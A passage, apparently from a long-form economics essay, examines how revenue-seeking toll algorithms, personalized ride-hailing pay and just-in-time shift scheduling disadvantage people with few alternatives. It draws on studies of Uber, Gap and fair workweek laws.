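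An algorithm that aims at revenue can use the fact that some drivers will pay almost any price. If it changes the price in small steps, it may stop at $3.50, because revenue reaches $2,450 an hour there and falls at slightly higher prices. But if it tries $7, 400 people will still pay. It will then climb to $15 and collect $6,000 an hour from a lane that is 60% empty, while the flexible drivers crowd into the free lanes. The urgent drivers pay $800 an hour in total under the first algorithm and $6,000 under the one that aims at revenue. As with the Lerner rule, better knowledge of who cannot leave makes those people worse off.

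*Modeling Mode and Departure Time Responses to Congestion Pricing* (2026) finds that drivers who travel at their preferred time respond least to tolls. It calls them "suitable targets for higher tolls" because they would provide reliable revenue without changing their behavior much. But a congestion toll is meant to reduce traffic by changing behavior, so their weak response is a reason to expect little benefit from charging them.

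Washington's algorithm sets tolls to keep the lane moving quickly, which protects urgent drivers as long as enough other people will leave the lane. On most mornings in 2019, the toll for the full length of Interstate 405 reached its $10 ceiling by eight o'clock. The lanes kept missing their speed target, FOX 13 Seattle's *I-405 and SR 167 tolling* reported, and in March 2024 the state raised the ceiling to $15. Cook and Li note that the state had considered an increase partly to make up revenue lost during the pandemic. A state traffic official told HeraldNet, in *I-405 express lanes soon to become more expensive for commuters*, that drivers pay the maximum on only about 4% of trips, when the lane is nearly full.

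## What happens when a pay algorithm learns who will accept less?

An express lane charges the same toll to everyone who enters at the same moment, so an operator that wants flexible drivers in the lane cannot also charge urgent drivers $15. A ride-hailing platform such as Uber makes a separate pay offer for every trip and can, in principle, offer each driver a different amount.

When Uber started in Britain, passengers paid a rate per mile and per minute, and drivers received the fare minus Uber's share of 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists the known inputs, which include the pickup and drop-off points, the time, and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber does not disclose the others.

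An Uber driver receives each trip as an offer on her phone. She has a few seconds to decide, and if she declines, the trip goes to someone else. Uber records which offers she accepts, where she is and how long she stays logged in. When British drivers used data protection law to request their records, the company typically sent each of them 40 to 45 files. But those files do not show why a driver accepted an offer.

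### How "no alternative" becomes "low reservation wage"

A reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a worker accepts a job or task. It depends partly on what else she could do with the time. In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, a study of Uber drivers, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) point out that it reflects other jobs and work at home as well as leisure. A driver with no other source of income therefore has a low reservation wage, even if she thinks the pay is bad. Software that predicts she will accept a low offer is correct, but it is a mistake to treat her low reservation wage as a measure of how little she minds the work.

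In a hypothetical example, a passenger pays $20 for a trip, and the platform tries four pay levels on two drivers. One driver has a car payment due on Friday, while the other keeps a rival app open and takes the better offer. The platform earns nothing if a driver refuses the trip.

| Pay offered | Driver with the car payment accepts | Platform's average earnings per offer | Driver with the rival app accepts | Platform's average earnings per offer |
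|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90% | $9.90 | 10% | $1.10 |
| $11 | 95% | $8.55 | 40% | $3.60 |
| $13 | 95% | $6.65 | 80% | $5.60 |
| $15 | 100% | $5.00 | 90% | $4.50 |

If the platform has to pay both drivers the same amount, it earns the most by paying each $13. If it can make separate offers, it still pays $13 to the driver with the rival app but cuts pay for the driver with the car payment to $9. Its earnings on a pair of offers rise from $12.25 to $15.50, and the whole gain comes from the driver whose pay was cut.

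The platform can find the $9 offer without knowing about her debt, because it only needs to vary the pay and count acceptances. Buchholz (2024), in slides discussing the paper *Driving the Drivers*, lists "cost discovery via repeated observation" among the sources of a platform's market power.

A platform can misread refusals too. A mother may decline a $13 trip at two o'clock because it ends 40 minutes from her son's school. In the data, she looks like a driver holding out for $15. Offering her more would not change her decision, and a system that sends fewer trips to drivers who refuse them would penalize her for having to pick up her son.

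It is unclear how closely real platforms follow this example. On an investor call in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described the company's focus as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and said it was targeting trips based on drivers' preferences or patterns of behavior. The public radio station WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who opened the app in the same room were offered different pay for nearly identical jobs. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports similar results with both Uber and Lyft when drivers put their phones side by side. These tests show that two people can be offered different pay for the same work, but not why. The cause could be a random trial or a few seconds' difference in timing.

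### What happened to pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps gig workers obtain their data. They analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 per hour logged in, after adjusting for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Uber prefers to count only the time drivers spend carrying a passenger or on the way to one. On that basis, pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91 per hour.

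Longer waits seem to account for most of the fall in pay. Pay fell by 3% for time on a job but by 14% for all time logged in, which implies that the share of time drivers spent on jobs dropped from about 60% to 53%. Drivers blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive. Extra drivers cost Uber little because it doesn't pay them to wait, and someone who has waited half an hour is more likely to take a poor offer. A platform can therefore lower pay without learning anything about individual drivers.

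Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its share of the typical trip rose to 29%. It also took larger shares of more expensive trips. If it keeps 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £18.50 of the £50 total, or 37%. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more for each hour a driver worked on trips in 2023–24 than in 2020–22. The comparison is less reliable because the earlier period includes the pandemic.

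Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before and did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked, but the drivers whose pay rose had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered.

Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused these changes. The drivers volunteered their data, perhaps because they were already unhappy with Uber, and passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period.

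### Do drivers who refuse less get paid less?

Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, presented at a seminar in April 2026, is better designed to isolate the effect of the pay system. Uber began a staggered move to algorithmic pay in the United States in 2022, and the paper compares drivers already on the new system with those not yet on it. Average pay per trip fell, and it fell most for the drivers who refused the fewest offers. Pay also became more individualized and more unequal, while fares and waiting times fell.

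This can be consistent with the British finding that the better-paid drivers accepted slightly more trips, because Kala measures pay per trip and Binns and colleagues measure pay per hour. A driver who takes every $9 trip may complete three in an hour and earn $27, while one who waits for $13 trips completes two and earns $26. The first driver earns $1 more but has to make an extra trip and pay for the fuel.

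If drivers who accept most offers earn less per trip, that alone does not prove that the software offered them less. Suppose every driver gets equal numbers of $8 and $14 offers. A driver who accepts them all averages $11 a trip, while one who refuses the $8 offers averages $14. Determining whether the software personalizes pay requires a record of every offer, including the ones drivers refused.

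Binns and colleagues tried to predict pay from more than 60 features of each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. Their models explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2022 and 89% in 2024, which suggests that most of the variation under dynamic pricing still comes from the trip rather than the driver. However, a 10% pay cut for one driver would barely affect those percentages, because pay varies much more than that between trips. An airport run, for example, pays several times as much as a short trip across town.

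The pay formula changed abruptly. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. For drivers who had spent years learning where and when to work, that knowledge probably became much less useful. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could eventually learn the new pattern, but those who needed the money had to keep working while they learned it.

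### A platform that rewards long hours

A platform can also put inflexible drivers at a disadvantage while paying everyone at the same rate. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies a large Asian ride-hailing company that uses one fare schedule for all its drivers but gives some of them priority for jobs. When a passenger requests a ride, the software favors high-scoring drivers within three kilometers. Drivers earn points for the hours they worked over the previous thirty days, with extra points for working at midday and at night. The company shows drivers the scoring formula.

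The researchers had December 2018 records for 40,104 drivers in a city of about 11 million people. They classed a driver as "high-performing" if he worked at least two consecutive hours at midday or at night on 8 or more of the month's 21 workdays. The label doesn't measure how well he drove. These drivers earned 8% more per hour than others working in the same hour, mainly because they got 7% more orders and waited 10.5% less. The researchers found no sign that they earned more by driving faster, choosing better districts or refusing bad trips.

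The company benefits because it can reward drivers for working unpopular hours without paying a higher rate. Suppose it pays $18 an hour at all times. A driver would work a daytime hour for as little as $10, but wouldn't work a night hour for less than $22. The night hour alone leaves her $4 worse off. But if working it also gets her a paid daytime hour that she would otherwise have spent waiting, she gains $8 there and comes out $4 ahead. A driver who cannot work nights loses that daytime hour to her.

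A driver who works in a warehouse until four and then drives until seven is on the road when many people want rides, but those hours earn him no extra points, and his monthly total is low. His score reflects his hours but not the warehouse job, so the software gives him fewer trips, as if he had chosen to be less committed.

In the researchers' simulation, ending the preference would lead about a tenth of drivers to switch to more flexible schedules, and those drivers would be 3.51% better off. Fares would rise by 7.79%, and both passengers and the company would be worse off. So would some drivers, especially those from outside the city, who tend to work long hours with or without the preference. They often lack the local household registration that affects access to schools, housing and jobs. The score therefore penalizes people who cannot work long days, and some of the people it rewards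 may have few alternatives to working them.

### How drivers respond when pay rises

To set pay by elasticity, a platform needs to know how much each group of drivers would work at different rates. Uber has run experiments that could measure this. *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018) describes trials in Boston and Houston in which randomly selected drivers could earn 25% to 39% more for a week. Oehlsen had worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

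Some of these drivers could not work for Lyft, Uber's main rival. Lyft did not operate in Houston during one trial, and in Boston it rejected cars made before 2004, while Uber accepted cars from 2001 onward. A 10% pay rise led drivers without access to Lyft to work 8% more hours for Uber, compared with 12.8% more for drivers with access. Some of the difference was probably due to drivers moving hours from Lyft to Uber. These estimates are imprecise, but bonus payments in another large city produced a similar gap.

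*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen 2026), the newer version of the study, finds that access to one competitor nearly doubles drivers' elasticity and lowers the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%. These figures fit the wage rule if the markdown is a share of what the driver's work is worth. If an hour's work is worth $30, a profit-maximizing platform would pay about $15 to a driver who has a rival app and less than $10 to one who does not. Uber's fee during the experiments was well below these markdowns, at 20% to 28% of what drivers took in.

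A car's age is one of the few limits on a driver's choices that a researcher can check. It affects whether the driver can work for Lyft, though people with old cars may also differ in other ways, such as having less money. A researcher can't tell from the car's age whether the driver could get a job outside ride-hailing.

In the first Houston trial, drivers who averaged 5 to 15 hours a week responded most to higher pay, and those who averaged 25 to 40 responded least. A platform that set pay by how strongly drivers respond to it would offer the least to people who already drove the most and probably depended most on the income. Women were about twice as responsive to pay as men but no less willing to switch platforms, so Caldwell and Oehlsen found little incentive for platforms to pay women less.

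Chen, Ding and colleagues, who also used a pay experiment at Uber, found less evidence that a rival platform matters. Their results hardly changed when they looked only at drivers who were ineligible for Lyft. They found large differences in reservation wages, which were on average 106% higher for women than for men and much higher for occasional drivers than for full-time ones. They also identified a group of evening drivers who would need high pay to work during the day, "possibly" because they had daytime jobs, which the researchers could not confirm from the pay records.

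### Surge pricing and drivers who cannot choose busy hours

Surge pricing raises fares and pay when and where passengers outnumber drivers. It varies by place and time, not by person, but it still affects drivers differently depending on when they can work. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to compare surge pricing with simulated prices that do not change with demand. Surge pricing produced a net gain of 2.15% of the money passengers paid. Passengers gained 3.57%, drivers lost 0.98% (about 12 cents on a $12 fare), and Uber's short-term profit fell by 0.50%.

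Castillo's 2020 draft, which studied Houston before Lyft returned in 2017, explains the difference. Surge pricing saves time for everyone, but passengers are often in a hurry and value that time more than drivers do. It also allows lower prices on average, because Uber does not have to charge a high price all day to have enough cars on a Friday night. It raises earnings for drivers who work at busy times and lowers them for those who work at quiet times.

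Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. Someone who drives twelve hours a day cannot avoid the quiet periods. Tang's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* reports a similar result from two Chinese cities, where surge pricing cut full-time drivers' weekly earnings by 7.8% and raised part-time drivers' by 21.3%. Part-timers increased their hours by 17%, while full-timers had less room to increase theirs.

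Higher fares alone might not help these drivers for long. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), two of whom worked at Uber, found in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that drivers earned more per hour at first when the company raised fares. Drivers then worked more hours and passengers took fewer trips, so drivers spent more of their time waiting and the gain in hourly pay did not last. A driver already working every hour she could would have gained at first, then lost trips to drivers with more time.

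### The case for flexible work

Defenders of the platforms emphasize that drivers can work when they like. *The Value of Flexible Work*, by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, estimates that Uber drivers gain more than twice as much from the work as they would under less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work fixed schedules at the same pay. Flexibility matters most to people with hidden constraints. A mother who has to pick up her child from school at three can log off at half past two without asking a manager, which few shops or hospitals would allow.

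Platforms can also make the work more productive. *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* argues that drivers earn more when software assigns trips than when they pick trips themselves, because they spend less time searching. Passengers also get more reliable service. Chen and Sun (2025), in *More Than a Match*, a preliminary study of a Chinese freight platform, find that customers benefit when the software favors drivers with good records. If it assigned jobs at random among applicants, low-scoring drivers would gain about 2%, but high-scoring drivers, customers and the platform would lose. Kala's results and the Asian simulation support the claim that algorithms can lower fares, although Binns and colleagues found that British passengers were paying more.

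Most of this evidence is about flexible hours and better matching, and a platform can offer both without personalized pay. Uber drivers chose their own hours for years under a fixed commission, and the Asian company uses the same fare schedule for everyone. There is less evidence for personalized pay itself. It might let a platform attract a driver who would otherwise refuse a trip, without raising pay for everyone, and some of the savings might reach passengers.

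Economists measure a driver's gain as the difference between her pay and her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept. The worse her alternatives are, the lower her reservation wage and the larger her measured gain. A driver who would miss her rent without the app therefore appears to benefit more than one who could easily find other work, and in a sense she does, because losing the app would hurt her more. But her measured gain is also the amount that a personalized pay system could cut from her pay before she quit.

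### Dubal's case against personalized pay

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that platforms have applied price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different prices for the same thing, to wages. She draws on several years of research among drivers who were organizing for better conditions. Most of them planned their work around an income target. The time it took to reach that target kept changing under a pay system they could not see into, so long hours no longer guaranteed a decent income. Dubal argues that this breaks a long-standing norm of fair pay for hard work, and she proposes a legal restriction that workers could not sign away.

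When pay falls, drivers who need a fixed income have to work longer. A British driver who needed to take in £1,000 a week before costs would have worked 45 hours a week in the year before dynamic pricing and more than 52 in the year after. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, interviewed a driver it calls Zara, who works six days a week for up to thirteen hours a day. She said she was exhausted but could not cover her bills if she took the next day off.

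In the experiments at Uber, drivers on average worked more when pay rose, whereas a fixed target would have led them to work less. But the experiments included only people who averaged up to 25 hours a week in Boston and up to 40 in Houston, so someone with Zara's hours would not have qualified. The raise also lasted just a week, which may be too short to change how a person covers her regular bills.

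Dubal and the platforms disagree most sharply about what an acceptance means. One driver told Binns and colleagues that Uber had answered his complaint about pay with "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it." Another said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option." By Uber's reasoning, a driver who finds an offer too low can refuse it. That is a realistic option for the driver with the rival app in the earlier example, but the driver with the car payment would have to find $9 somewhere else by Friday.

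### Data that would reveal the constraint

None of these studies measures the constraint itself. Caldwell and Oehlsen know the age of a driver's car, and Chen, Luo and Yuan know whether he has local registration, but neither fact shows why he took a particular trip. Kala's finding about refusals and the scores on the Asian platform describe only what drivers did.

Researchers would need a record of every offer a driver received, with some of the pay varied at random. They would also need to ask her about other jobs, care duties, savings and debts, and when any of these changed. If the lowest pay she accepted rose after she made the last payment on her car, the debt had probably led her to accept less. If it stayed the same, she may have been content with the pay all along, or she may have had another bill to pay, which the survey would also have to ask about.

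## What happens when scheduling software treats workers' hours as adjustable?

Shops and restaurants can ask workers about their limits, while toll operators and ride-hailing platforms have to infer people's limits from what they do. A new worker usually fills in an availability form with the hours when she can work, and scheduling software assigns her shifts within those hours. The form ought to prevent many of the errors that toll and pay systems make, but her limits are more complicated than it allows for, and she may lose hours if she admits to them.

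### From a sales forecast to a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, describes how retail chains usually build a schedule. Head office starts with a store's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year, adjusts them for business trends and the weather, and converts the result into hours of labor. Software then gives those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers according to their availability.

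Because customer numbers rise and fall during the day, the software has to match staff to demand over short intervals. A simple version of its task is:

minimize the sum of (hourly wage × hours assigned) over all workers, subject to two conditions:

- in every interval, staff on duty ≥ staff needed
- nobody works outside her stated availability

Suppose a clothes shop expects 100 customers an hour from noon to four on Saturday. It needs one worker for every 20 customers an hour, so it schedules five people at $16 an hour. On Thursday, the forecast changes to heavy rain, and the shop lowers its estimate to 60 customers an hour. Three workers are enough for that, so the cheapest option is to cancel two of the four-hour shifts, which saves $128. Setting or changing shifts at short notice to match predicted demand is called just-in-time scheduling.

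One of the two workers has already paid a sitter $50 and turned down a Saturday shift at a café. Wages are the only cost in the formula, so it omits both losses and assigns no cost to replacing Tuesday's schedule with Thursday's.

Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, uses a model that includes the missing term. It assumes that the harm to a worker grows with the square of the change in her hours. In simplified notation, the best cut on a quiet day is

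hours cut = *s* ÷ (2 × (*d* + *c*))

Here *s* is the employer's saving per hour when it starts to cut hours. That saving falls by 2*d* with each hour cut, because the remaining work matters more. The worker's cost is *c* × (hours cut)².

Suppose the employer's saving starts at $8 an hour and falls by $4 with each hour cut, so *d* is 2. Software that ignores the worker's cost will cut two hours and save the employer $8. If *c* is actually 6, those two hours cost the worker $24. The best cut for the two of them together is half an hour, which saves the employer $3.50 and costs the worker $1.50. Programmers could easily add the worker's cost to the software, but they would need a value for *c*, which an availability form does not provide.

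### What an availability form leaves out

Most availability forms amount to a yes or no for each block of hours. A mother may be free on Saturday if she learns of the shift by Monday, but not if she learns of it on Friday. She may be able to close the shop at ten at night or open it at six in the morning, but not close one night and open the next morning. If she has a second job, she cannot say when she is free until the other employer posts its schedule.

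An experiment at the Gap clothing chain, described below, provides some evidence of how much advance notice matters. Workers could use an app to offer their shifts to colleagues, who took 72% of the shifts offered at least a week ahead, about half of those offered one to three days ahead, and 30% of those offered less than 24 hours ahead. The late offers may have included more unpopular shifts, but the pattern is consistent with workers being able to change their plans a week ahead but not a day ahead.

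The form also gives workers a reason to overstate their availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than they receive, according to Williams and colleagues, so anyone who rules out evenings has fewer chances at the remaining hours. Employers benefit from this surplus availability. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) describes how firms keep a "bench" of part-timers who want more work and can fill in when demand rises.

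Someone who needs 25 hours a week may therefore declare herself free for 60, and the software will treat all 60 as equally convenient for her. Bruey, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Unpredictable and Unstable*, surveyed fast food workers in Los Angeles County and found that 68% wanted more hours than they usually got and 67% felt they had to keep even their personal time open for work. The survey doesn't show how many had overstated their availability on a form, but it does show that the hours workers keep open for work often include personal time.

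Unpredictable scheduling can also make workers less available. At Gap, 49% of part-timers had a second job, and about half wanted more hours at Gap. Because they could not count on those hours, they filled the time with other commitments and then had to refuse when a manager asked them to stay late. Managers who wanted to offer longer, steadier hours found that many of their staff could no longer work them.

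### Costs that the schedule does not count

Some of the harm to workers also hurts the employer, through lateness, absence and resignations. Gap managers told Williams and colleagues that staff arrived on time more often when their shifts started at the same hour, because they could take the same bus every day. But the $128 saved on a rainy Saturday appears in payroll immediately, while the cost of replacing someone who quits in March falls in a different month and often in a different budget.

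Bergman, David and Song studied resignations at a company that employs 2,100 full-time and 1,000 part-time nurses to visit patients at home, using more than three years of records, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton. Thirty days of highly variable schedules in a year increased a full-time nurse's chance of quitting by 20%. If 20 in 100 nurses would otherwise have quit, 24 would quit with those schedules. These nurses were salaried, so the effect probably came from disruption to their time rather than their pay, whereas hourly workers face disruption to both.

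The researchers also simulated schedules with the same patients and staff. Spreading each nurse's visits more evenly over her week reduced the variability of full-timers' schedules by 34%. Passing extra visits to part-timers reduced it by 11%, but presumably made the part-timers' weeks less predictable. Bergman said that companies calculate how pay changes affect turnover, but that none calculates the effect of variable schedules.

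Changing workers' hours at short notice can reduce sales, but it does not always do so. Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou studied 1.4 million transactions in 2016 at 25 restaurants in one American chain, as one of them explains in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*. Servers normally learned their shifts a week ahead. When managers gave them an extra shift at about two days' notice, customers' bills were no smaller than usual. When managers asked them on the day to stay late, bills were 4.4% smaller, because servers recommended extra or more expensive items less often. The short-notice shifts averaged six hours and the extensions only two and a half, so the extra pay may have made up for the inconvenience of the shifts but not of the extensions. The researchers estimate that restaurants could raise profits by up to 1% by relying less on same-day extensions.

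The restaurant results support short-notice scheduling from the employer's point of view, but they cover only people who worked the extra shifts. The sales data leave out a server who could not find a sitter in two days, so they don't show what the offer was worth to her or whether she lost later shifts by refusing it.

Other harms fall on workers' families and never reach the employer. The Shift Project (2026), a research group that surveys American service workers, reports that children whose parents have unstable schedules are at greater risk of wheezing and of emergency visits for asthma. This is an association, and families with unstable schedules differ in other ways, but the researchers plausibly suggest that parents with less control of their time have more trouble managing a child's treatment.

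Forecasts can also hide the losses. If a store has too few staff one December, some customers leave without buying anything. Head office then uses those low sales to plan the next December and allows too few hours again. Like the toll analyst who studied prices the software had set, head office is using data that partly reflects the system's own earlier decisions.

### The Gap experiment

The best evidence that steadier schedules can pay for themselves comes from an experiment in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Just before it began, Gap told all its American stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which workers have to keep free even though a manager may cancel them a few hours before they start. Nine stores made only those changes. The other 19 also adopted five new practices:

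- an app that let workers swap shifts without going through a manager
- standard start and end times for the store's shifts
- more similar days and times for each worker from week to week
- an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at fixed times, in the 13 stores where the researchers expected them to raise sales

Managers usually had to override part or all of the software's schedule to do this. The software did not let them copy a good schedule from one week to the next, and it treated workers as interchangeable, although managers knew who was good at the till and who depended on a particular bus. Some people at head office had dismissed managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors encouraged.

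*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) found that the new practices raised sales by 3.3% and reduced hours of labor by 1.8%. Sales per hour of labor, the study's measure of productivity, rose by 5.1%. The researchers compared all the stores assigned to the new practices with the others, however fully each manager carried them out, so the result is not limited to the most enthusiastic managers. An earlier report by the same team put the increase in sales at 7%.

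Schedules became only somewhat steadier. Workers started or finished at least 15 minutes earlier or later than posted on 41% of shifts in weeks with the new practices, compared with 46% in other weeks. Experienced staff were more likely to stay, although overall turnover did not change. The researchers attribute the financial gains mainly to better-run stores, with tidier floors and staff who knew the stock.

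The experiment has important limits. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, but three others that had helped develop the practices went straight into the group that used them. All the managers had volunteered. Because each store adopted several practices at once, the results cannot show which ones mattered, and the extra staff may account for some of the increase in sales. The experiment also did not test two weeks' notice or the end of on-call shifts, because both groups had these changes.

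It was also less successful for workers who needed money. The core group's average rose from 21 hours a week to 26, but the group included only 77 people. Most part-timers got no more hours than before, though about half wanted more. Part of the increase in productivity came from the 1.8% reduction in labor, which means fewer paid hours. Workers chose to give up some of those hours through the app, so the reduction was not all a loss to them.

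### Who pays for a quiet day?

Employers argue that someone has to bear the risk of a quiet day. Customers do stay home when it rains, and a café that pays five people to do the work of three has to recover the money through higher prices, lower wages or fewer jobs. Labor makes up about 85% of a shop's controllable costs, according to Williams and colleagues, and Brookings puts the average restaurant's profit at 3% to 5% of sales. Flexible staffing also helps when a worker doesn't show up.

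At present, hourly workers bear much of the risk. Farkas analyzed data from Homebase, which provides scheduling and payroll software to small businesses. The records show the hours scheduled as of the previous day and the hours worked for about 865,000 employees of restaurants, cafés and shops from 2016 to 2022. On average, the two differed by about 1.3 hours a day. Restaurant and café employees were scheduled for 25.5 hours a week but worked 23.1. At their average wage of $11.20, they earned about $27 a week less than they could expect from the schedule. Lower-paid employees tended to lose hours and higher-paid ones to gain them.

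Some of these changes suited the workers, since the software also lets them swap shifts and ask for time off. To isolate changes that came from the business, Farkas looked at the weather. The gap between scheduled and actual hours was 10% to 15% larger than usual on days below 30°F and 10% to 38% larger on days of heavy rain. Some employees may have stayed home because they could not get to work, but just-in-time scheduling would also produce this pattern when customers stay away.

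These changes are hard to predict, which makes them hard for workers to plan around. Farkas trained a machine learning model to predict a worker's scheduled hours for the next day from the previous two weeks' schedules, the hours worked, the weather and other details. Its predictions were typically off by 1.84 hours, more than a quarter of an average day's work. A parent booking child care probably couldn't predict their hours much more accurately.

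Higher minimum wages seem to make schedules less stable. In Farkas's model, an employer limits changes to a worker's hours because the worker would otherwise want higher pay or leave. If the law raises her pay, she has more reason to stay, so the employer can change her hours more without losing her. After eight states raised their minimum wage by more than a dollar, the week-to-week variation in affected workers' hours roughly doubled, although their average hours did not clearly fall. The increase appeared larger where unemployment was high and workers had fewer other jobs to go to, but the difference was not statistically significant.

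This supports the employers' claim that stability costs money. It is harder to say how much workers lost. Farkas estimates that the extra last-minute changes cost them $1 to $2 a week, out of a $10 increase in weekly pay. A broader estimate of $13 to $30 would exceed that increase, but it counts each added hour of variation as partly wasted time. Someone whose week changes from 20 hours to 24 may have wanted the extra four hours.

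An employer can usually bear a quiet day more easily than a worker can, because it can make up the loss on busy days or borrow. About a third of the Los Angeles fast food workers doubted they could find $400 for an emergency. This argument is weaker for a café with six employees than for a national chain.

Employers also cause some of the variation in hours. At Gap, week-to-week changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in paid hours. Managers blamed executive visits and late changes to deliveries and promotions. One manager who expected 250 boxes received 11, and another had to add at least 100 hours of work for a visit announced four days ahead. These accounts do not show how much of the other 70% came from head office. But a company that stops moving its promotions at the last minute can give workers steadier hours without taking on more risk from the weather.

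### Laws that put a price on late changes

*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reviews the fair workweek laws that nine American cities and the state of Oregon have passed since 2015. Most require large employers in industries such as retail and food service to post schedules 14 days ahead and to pay workers extra for later changes. Most also let workers refuse a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning, and give them a bonus if they accept one. A worker can refuse without proving that she has a long bus ride or a child to take to school, but this right will not help her much if she fears losing shifts for using it.

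These laws add a cost to the scheduling formula when the employer changes a shift. Several, including those in Seattle and Los Angeles, require half pay for canceled hours. In the rainy Saturday example, canceling a four-hour shift would cost the shop $32 and save it $64 in wages. The cheapest schedule would still cancel both shifts, but each worker would receive $32 toward her losses.

This may help explain why the laws have affected notice more than cancellations. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez, 2026) used surveys of 87,123 workers to study five of the laws. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points compared with similar workers elsewhere. Clopenings fell by 8 points and changes to shift times by 7, but the study found no clear effect on canceled or on-call shifts. It also found no sign that employers had cut wages,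 benefits or usual hours to compensate.

Earlier notice does not make workers' schedules more consistent from week to week. In a study included in Schneider and Harknett's review, Kwon and Raman examined records from three large retailers in Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles. Workers learned their schedules sooner, but their days and start times were no more consistent. A parent who knows her shifts about two weeks ahead can book a sitter, but she still may not be able to use a child care place that covers the same days every week.

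Many employers also seem to ignore the rules. After Seattle's law took effect, almost half of the workers it covered still had less than two weeks' notice. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in Seattle, Chicago and New York for *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?* and found that most of those in Chicago and New York also had less than two weeks' notice. Covered workers were no more likely than others nearby to receive pay for canceled shifts. Schneider and colleagues found that the laws' effects differed widely between places and concluded that local enforcement matters.

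Workers seem to have benefited where schedules did improve. In Seattle, the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points and the share who suffered material hardship fell by 10, according to another study in the review.

### Do the laws cost jobs?

Economic theory does not clearly predict how penalties for schedule changes affect employment. In Pickens and Sojourner's model, a penalty for canceling shifts leads employers to schedule fewer people and keep a larger pool of workers they can call in, so more people have jobs but each gets fewer hours. A penalty for adding shifts has the opposite effect. New York's fast food law includes both, with higher penalties for removing hours than for adding them. Pickens and Sojourner found no effect on total employment in the city's fast food restaurants, perhaps because the two effects canceled out or, as they think more likely, because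 neither was large. Weak enforcement could also explain the result.

Some studies have found harm. Yelowitz estimated that four of the laws increased part-time work by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. Yelowitz assumed that people work in the city where they live, which probably misclassifies many commuters. Kwon and Raman found no reduction in total hours, but they found a 12% drop in new hiring in Philadelphia.

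In some of the comparisons in Gruber's study of Oregon, women's employment and hours fell slightly while men's rose, a shift that total employment figures would not show. One possible reason is that managers saw men as easier to schedule within the new rules. If so, a law meant to protect people with little control over their time could encourage employers to hire people with fewer duties outside work. The evidence is mixed, but it is a reason to track who gets the hours as well as how many there are.

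### Los Angeles and the role of software

The largest measured improvements come from Los Angeles, which began to regulate retailers with at least 300 employees in April 2023. Bruey and colleagues compared retail workers in the city with those in parts of California that had no such law. They estimate how much the law reduced the share of workers who reported each problem:

| Problem | Reduction, in percentage points |
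|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 18 |
| An on-call shift in the past month | 22 |
| A canceled shift in the past month | 17 |
| A clopening in the past month | 32 |
| A change to a shift's timing in the past month | No clear change |

The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the survey reached relatively few workers covered by the law. It recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads, so they may not be typical. Schedules in Los Angeles had also been less predictable than in the rest of the state, which left more room for improvement. Still, several problems became less common in the city and changed little elsewhere in the state, which is hard to explain by a statewide trend.

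It is less encouraging that shift timing did not change. An employer who asks a worker to stay an extra hour pays a penalty of only one hour's wages, and this may be the change that most disrupts her evening. The restaurant study suggests that such requests also reduce sales, so an employer could have reason to avoid them even without a penalty.

Scheduling software affects whether employers comply with these laws and what managers believe the laws require. A program that shows a manager the $32 penalty before she cancels a shift makes it part of her decision, while one that adds the penalty to payroll afterward may not change what she does. Either way, the penalty is the same for a student who is glad to have Saturday off and for a mother who has already paid the sitter.

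## What happens when faster work is read as spare capacity?

Work targets often change behavior as intended. A warehouse picker, who takes items off shelves to fill orders, can usually speed up for a while to avoid a warning, perhaps by twisting instead of stepping or by ignoring a sore shoulder. The software counts the extra items but does not record the strain on the picker's body.

### A target that rises because people meet it

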